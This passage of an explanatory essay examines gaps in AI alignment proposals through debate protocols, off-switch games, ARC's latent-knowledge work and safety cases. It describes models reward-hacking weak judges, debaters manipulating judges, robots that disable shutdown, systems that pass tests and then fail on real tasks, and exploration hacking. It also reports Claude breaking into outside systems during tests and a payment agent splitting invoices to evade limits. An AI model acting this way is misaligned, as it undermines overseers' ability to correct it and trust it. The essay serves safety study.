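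An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The three researchers who found and fixed the mistake are now co-authors of the paper, and they later designed a third protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example in which a claim counts as true if most published papers on it support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 do, a single lie could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob win outright by showing that an argument is this delicate.

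In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and the guarantee against a dishonest Alice held only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does.

The number of debates needed still grows quickly with the depth of the argument. If each paper's findings rest on further claims with the same odds, and so on for five levels, Bob catches a lie in about one debate out of 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024. He then needs about 4,700 debates, each ending in a human judgement, for a 99% chance of catching it. That is much less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level, but it's still a lot for one question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do essentially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Doing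 better would require an assumption about how people judge.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) also questions the premises that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It shows that a single AI can prove its answer to a judge without an opponent, but only if the answer survives a small share of wrong judgements or the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Surviving a few wrong judgements is much the same as stability. Researchers reached this requirement from two directions, so it probably isn't an accident of one proof. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

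### Real judges

All of these theorems define the right answer as the one human judgement supports, so they offer no protection when that judgement is wrong. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well judges do.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development they were unlikely to know much about. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Among people who then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise among people who heard from a single AI adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Having an opposing AI therefore seems to help, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence,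 gave an accuracy of 65.3%, and letting groups discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

Human time is expensive, so developers would probably leave most of the judging to AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Judges also respond to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The figure probably overstates the effect of a typical technique,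 because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. But a debater trained to win would also select techniques that sway judges. The effects might partly cancel out if both sides learned the same techniques, but the experiment didn't test this.

In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented this. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between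 training with the judge alone and training on the answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas a developer using the judge alone would have needed an answer key to know when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but it also keeps the critic from properly explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably lead them to exploit the judge.

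These experiments already show an assumption gap, since the theorems need correct judgements and both people and models make systematic mistakes. There is less evidence about what happens as debaters become much more capable than their judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four kinds of oversight game, in which debate had the highest success rate but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

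### What a developer would have to show

In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four steps:

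1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate low.
4. Rare errors can't cause a disaster, because the system works in a closed data centre that its developers regularly reset.

The claim about training runs into a problem called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a system tries. A system with its own goals might avoid trying an honest argument that would win, and training would then never teach it to argue honestly. Buhl and colleagues listed several ideas for detecting this but didn't know how to rule it out. The table compares their main assumptions with the evidence.

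| Assumption | Gap if it is false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tries every strategy that would earn it much more reward | Assumption gap | Only predicted for debate |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Model gap | They worked for human debaters; newer protocols rule them out on paper |
| Small errors in judgement don't change the conclusion | Cost gap, because the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful | Only predicted; Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence blank |
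| Judges reliably reward correct answers | Assumption gap | Already shown, in people and in AI models |
| A few errors do little harm | Model gap | Only predicted; it depends on where people use the system |

The last assumption is stronger than it looks. A system that makes a million decisions and gets one in a thousand wrong makes 1,000 errors. These may be harmless if they occur at random, but a system trying to do damage could make them on the decisions that matter most. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst possible result from every error, and they accept that their argument fails where even a few errors could be catastrophic.

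They had prover-estimator debate in mind but expected the argument to work with other protocols too. The theorem for prover-estimator debate later needed correcting. They didn't think anyone could yet use the sketch to make a strong case that a real system is safe.

### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

If training fails, people may want to switch the system off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) identifies conditions under which a robot would do better, by its own calculations, to leave its off switch working.

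In their game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can disable its switch and act, turn itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If the human knows what the action is worth and decides correctly, the three options are worth

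act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

turn itself off: 0

wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, in either direction. Waiting is then worth

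0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to wait for a human who is wrong more than 40% of the time. In this example, the limit on the human's error rate always equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes correct, and give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the incentive to defer shrinks as a system becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

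Later work found more conditions for a robot to leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot dealing with an imperfect human will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the human must also be the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, learn the value some other way, and then decide for itself.

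The most serious objection is that the robot's design may contain errors, which are one of the main reasons to have an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case it is. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth +54 in the bad case. This robot rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says about which case it is, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The chance that the robot is faulty and the case is bad is 5%, which produces an average loss of 2.5, more than the robots can gain on average from all the other cases.

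Carey notes that a wrong prior, the set of probabilities the robot starts with, can do the same damage as a wrong sign. In the earlier example, a robot that starts certain that its action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses by waiting for an imperfect one. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the robot's uncertainty is correct, and people are most likely to need the switch when that assumption is false.

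Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order solves the problem in Carey's first example. But the faulty robot will still avoid shutdown if it can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small verified module, similar to the use of seL4 to isolate a hacked camera. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proves that a robot with a small set of fixed goals will accept shutdown in an adapted version of the game. Developers would still have to give the robot those goals without making a sign error.

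Human error is an assumption gap for which we already have evidence. Among the Israeli psychology applicants whose lists could reveal an obvious mistake, nearly a fifth made it. At that error rate, the robot in the example would stop deferring once it was more than about 80% sure. The danger from wrong priors is still a prediction, because Carey's faulty robots are hypothetical. There is also an implementation gap. Today's language models don't calculate with an explicit prior over what people want, so we can't infer from the theorem whether they will let people switch them off.

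### Planning for the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, tries to find such failures before anyone builds the system. One researcher proposes a training method, and others try to describe a plausible way an AI could become capable that would make the method fail. The AI might, for example, reason in much longer chains than it did in training, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. If the method wouldn't work on such an AI, ARC counts that as a failure, even if nobody has seen an AI behave that way.

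ARC's best-known problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report information it holds internally. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI might represent internally that the diamond is gone but still predict video that looks normal.

The obvious solution is to train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the AI's internal state, using cases where people know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the AI knows would do as well on these cases as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video fools people, and people can't supply correct answers for those cases. This is a specification gap, since the training rewards answers that people believe and the developers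 want answers that are true. In early 2022 ARC paid $274,000 in prizes for ideas, but none of them solved the worst case.

Since then, ARC has mainly worked on heuristic arguments. Unlike a proof, which has to be certain, a heuristic argument gives the best estimate from what someone has noticed so far, and it can change when they notice more. For example, if a city has two power lines, treating their failures as independent gives a reasonable estimate of the chance that both fail, until someone points out that storms bring down both. ARC hopes to use such arguments to explain why a network predicts a normal video on ordinary days. If the network later makes the same prediction and the explanation no longer accounts for it, something unusual has happened, perhaps a picture placed in front of the camera.

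By late 2025 ARC had narrowed its immediate goal to something it could measure. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on examples, at least as accurately as averaging over random examples would with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published a collection of tiny networks to practise on. One has 432 parameters, where GPT-3 had about 400 million times as many, and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC offered it as an open challenge because its researchers could not yet match random sampling on it.

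The gap in compute is therefore already visible on very small networks, although better methods could still close it. The dishonest reporter is a prediction, and Shlegeris mentioned a reason it might not come true. Some researchers expect a network that behaves well where people can check it to keep behaving well where they can't, because of how networks tend to learn. ARC deliberately avoids relying on this. It may therefore be working on a harder problem than the real one, but a solution would work even if those researchers are wrong.

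## How can the gaps in an alignment proposal be found before anyone relies on it?

ARC looks for failures by asking how a training method could go wrong on an AI that nobody has built yet. Reviewers can also start from past failures in other fields, if alignment resembles those fields closely enough.

### How far the comparison goes

Cryptographers have had a precise definition of a forged signature since 1984. It didn't cover an attacker who claims someone else's signature as their own, but attackers could use it to tell whether they had forged one. Researchers have no agreed definition of an aligned AI system. If a chatbot talks someone out of taking a job, people may disagree about whether anything went wrong, and then no experiment can settle whether the training method failed.

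An AI system may also work against the check. Cryptographers have always had to deal with clever attackers, but not with a cipher that helps the attackers. If a program passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, a tester can usually be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. But an AI system that recognises tests, and has a reason to pass them, could pass all 3,000 and then fail on every real task.

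Cryptographers also usually get a second chance when a weakness is found. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American agency that protects government communications, told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the reason, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). While testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies are keeping the methods secret and plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

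They can switch because there are replacements that the new weaknesses don't affect. Schneier on Security's *You Can’t Rush Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards* (2023) predicted that more algorithms would fail and advised engineers to build systems that can easily swap one for another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness. An AI system with the wrong goals, however, might resist replacement, and a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to replace it. This argument is strongest for very capable systems. When a chatbot misbehaves today, its developer can generally withdraw it.

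On the other hand, alignment researchers can use AI to produce both proofs and attacks with much less effort. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review in a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. Other researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but nobody had found a symmetry that an attacker could use.

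Once an attack is found, someone still has to check that it works. Anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours and looking at the recovered key. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but nobody can run it because it still takes far too many steps. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) concludes that checking is now the bottleneck. Flaws in alignment proposals will probably be hard to confirm, like the AES attack, because few of them will produce anything as clear as a recovered key.

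An imperfect method may be good enough. The Israeli psychology match succeeded even though many applicants misunderstood it. Engineers can also combine imperfect methods. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) recommends encrypting data with both an older method and a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. Pessimists can reply that combining methods helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and that a capable AI system could look for a flaw in each one.

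These differences affect how often proposals will fail and how much harm a failure will do. They give little reason to expect different kinds of gap, because any theorem about a real system needs a specification, a model and premises.

### Six checks

Each of the six gaps suggests a check that reviewers can carry out before anyone relies on a proposal.

| Gap | Check | Example for an alignment proposal |
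|---|---|---|
| Specification | Break the system on purpose and see whether it still passes | Train a model to lie about one subject, then run the usual tests |
| Model | List what the theorem's picture of the world leaves out | Ask what the AI could change that the theorem treats as fixed |
| Assumption | Rank the premises by how hard other people have tried to refute them | Find out whether anyone outside the company has tried to fool the human judges |
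| Implementation | Test the places where proved and unproved parts meet | Compare the tested model's instructions and tools with those of the released one |
| Cost | Put real sizes and error rates into the bounds | Count the human judgements that each answer needs |
| Adoption | Ask who has to use the method and what it costs them | Ask whether the company would still use it if a rival didn't |

### A gatekeeper for payments

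Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent proposes about 200 payments a day, worth £30,000 in total, and a small program called the gatekeeper approves or refuses each one. Its developers have proved that it never approves a payment above £5,000, never approves more than £50,000 in a calendar day, and approves payments only to companies on a list. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

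A reviewer starts by making 40 small changes to the gatekeeper's code, one at a time, and rerunning the proof after each. The proof fails for 37 of them. Of the other three, one only changes the wording of a log message, and one makes the gatekeeper refuse every payment, which breaks none of the rules. The third removes the check for invoices that the company has already paid, so the specification evidently allows paying the same invoice twice. Fonseca and colleagues automated this kind of negative testing. It can't find every missing requirement, because if the developers had never thought of duplicate invoices, there would have been no check to remove.

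So she also asks the company's accountants to describe the worst day the specification allows. One points out that the agent could spend £50,000 just before midnight and another £50,000 just after. The developers change the limit to cover any 24-hour period. But the agent could still send the full amount every working day to a supplier that delivers nothing, and lose £12.5 million a year without breaking a rule.

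To find out what the model omits, the reviewer lists every fact that the gatekeeper gets from elsewhere and asks who can change it. The approved list contains only names, and another program looks up the bank accounts. The agent can edit those account details because suppliers write to it when they change banks. An approved payment could therefore go to anyone. The company also runs two copies of the gatekeeper in case one crashes. Each copy keeps its own total, so the real limit is £100,000.

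People can miss an omission like this even when they are looking for it. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to be simulations, had access to the real internet, and that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents. But the scan had missed another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

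Next, the reviewer ranks the gatekeeper's premises by how hard people have tried to refute them:

| Premise | Attempts to refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the digital signature that tells the bank to pay | Cryptographers have tried for decades |
| The proof checker accepts no false proofs | People and AI agents have tried, and found several bugs in 2026 |
| The company's invoice-screening tool misses only 1% of false invoices | The tool's maker ran one test last month |
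| The agent won't split a large payment to get around the limit | Nobody has tried |

She begins at the bottom by giving the agent an invoice for £20,000. The agent proposes four payments of £5,000, and the gatekeeper approves all four.

The December announcement shows that even the top of the list isn't safe. How long a premise has survived matters less than how many capable people have attacked it and whether they had a reason to. Its defenders can also word it so narrowly that no known attack counts against it. In June 2026 someone defended ML-KEM by writing that no known attack used a particular feature of its lattices to beat the general methods at the sizes in use. As the cr.yp.to blog points out, this claim excludes timing attacks, which had already forced three rounds of emergency patches to ML-KEM's reference software. It was also out of date, because a paper from February had described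 a slightly better attack that used that feature.

About 3,000 lines of unproved code connect the gatekeeper to the bank. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a study by Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, who counted 0.45 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in one cryptographic library and 1.19 in another. At those rates, 3,000 lines would contain between one and four vulnerabilities. Payment software may have a higher or lower rate, and the figures leave out unreported vulnerabilities.

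The reviewer replaces the gatekeeper with a dummy that approves everything, then delays, repeats and cuts off messages. When the bank takes more than 30 seconds to answer, the connecting code sends the payment again, so one approval can produce two payments. She also checks that the verifier rejects a false claim and that the company has installed the version with the proof. Kobeissi proposes a similar audit, based on five ways the boundary between proved and unproved code can fail.

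The screening tool's 1% error rate looks good at first. If 50 of the 50,000 invoices that the agent handles each year are false, the tool should miss about one every two years. But this assumes that each false invoice arrives only once. An agent that wants to get one through can keep altering it and trying again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

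1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A limit of three attempts keeps it at about 3%. The tool also stops 0.5% of genuine invoices, or one each working day, so only about one in six of the invoices it stops is false.

Theorems also need to be checked at the sizes used in practice. ML-KEM uses lattices with at most 1,024 dimensions, but according to the cr.yp.to blog, the best complete proof that typical lattice problems are as hard as the worst ones doesn't work even for 10,000 dimensions.

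Reviewers should also work out what a reported attack would require at realistic sizes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by Claude, on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the lattices grow, the number of operations it needs rises much more slowly than for earlier attacks. But The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 cryptographers called its scale "galactic". Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions in use.

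Finally, the reviewer visits the accounts department, where staff check and pay every invoice above £5,000 themselves because the gatekeeper would refuse it. About ten of these arrive each day, on top of the 200 that the agent handles. At five minutes each, they cost the company about £6,000 a year, which is little compared with what the agent could lose. But the staff rarely see a fraud and may stop reading carefully, so the reviewer slips 20 false invoices into their work each month. If they reject 19 in January and only 12 in June, this safeguard, which the company's proof does not cover, is weakening. She also finds out who can raise the £5,000 limit, because an impatient manager may want to.

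She has found at least six ways for the company to lose money, although the proof has no mistakes. The agent used one of them when it split the £20,000 invoice, but she doesn't know whether it would use any of the others.

### What happens when everyone may attack

A single reviewer can find only the flaws that occur to her. NIST invited the whole field to attack the candidates for its post-quantum cryptography standards. It accepted 69 entries in 2017 and required their designers to publish full descriptions and working code. Over several rounds, researchers tried to break the entries, and NIST dropped the ones it found less promising.

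In 2023 Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, reported that 48% of all entries had turned out to be weaker than the contest's minimum. The figure was 25% among the entries that nobody had broken by the end of the first round, and 36% among those that NIST chose for the second round. NIST's choices may have done worse because they attracted more attackers, in which case some of the rejected entries have flaws that nobody has bothered to find.

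Some breaks came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the last three signature candidates in February 2022, when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key in a weekend on a laptop. In July, NIST moved the encryption scheme SIKE into a fourth round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour, using a theorem published in 1997. If NIST had ended the contest after three years, it might have chosen Rainbow as a standard.

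NIST later opened a second contest, for digital signatures only. It received 50 entries in 2023, accepted 40, and advanced 14 to the second round. In May 2026, nine advanced to the third round, including HAWK, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK's designers confirmed Claude's attack and withdrew the scheme 11 weeks later, on 29 July, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

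The contests worked, since attackers broke Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK before any of them became a standard. But the first contest took almost seven years to produce its standards, and AI companies release new models every few months. AI attackers could shorten the process considerably. Claude took less than three days to break HAWK, which had already been through two years of review.

A similar contest for alignment proposals would need a clear way to win. One team could train a hidden fault into a model, such as a habit of approving one supplier's false invoices, and challenge others to find it with the proposed method, so the organisers would know the right answer. A method that finds planted faults might still miss faults that arise by accident in training, or faults that the system itself conceals. The contest would also require developers to let outsiders examine their models, which many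 would prefer not to do.

### Safety cases

After all this testing, somebody has to record which premises the proposal depends on and what evidence supports each one. Engineers in the nuclear and offshore oil industries do this with a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the payments company, the main claim might be that the agent can't lose more than £100,000 before someone stops it. Three other claims support it:

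- The gatekeeper approves at most £50,000 in any 24 hours. The evidence is the proof, together with a fix that makes the two copies share one total.
- The bank makes only the payments that the gatekeeper approved. The evidence is the signature scheme and the tests of the connecting code.
- Staff notice a false payment and stop the agent within 48 hours. The evidence is the monthly test with false invoices.

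If the staff take ten days instead of two, the possible loss rises to £500,000, although the proof hasn't changed. Writing the argument down makes this easy to see. The company can then also name someone to retest each premise, and can work out what else to reconsider if one turns out to be false.

The main criticism of safety cases is that people usually write them to get a system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous.

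AI researchers have also started to write safety cases, such as the sketch for debate by Buhl and colleagues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how these researchers understand and justify the method. It uses a worked example to show how a safety case could address two dangers, AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that the process of gathering evidence could be attacked. For example, an AI agent could do this if it can edit its own test results.

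AI companies still fall short of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for severe risks. In one of the 2025 policies quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the company promises an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged outside reviews of the companies' models to be "far from independent". It also noted that xAI had set numerical limits without specifying what would happen if a model exceeded them.

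The companies published fuller policies in 2026, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also found the largest companies had weakened important commitments. This is an adoption gap, because a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes expensive.

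Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined eight public documents from four developers and notes that the evidence most important to a decision may never leave the company. According to Barrett and colleagues, businesses that build on these models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but developers don't provide one. The payments company would therefore have to design its safeguards without knowing how its agent is likely to behave, which is a good reason to choose a gatekeeper whose proof assumes nothing about the agent.
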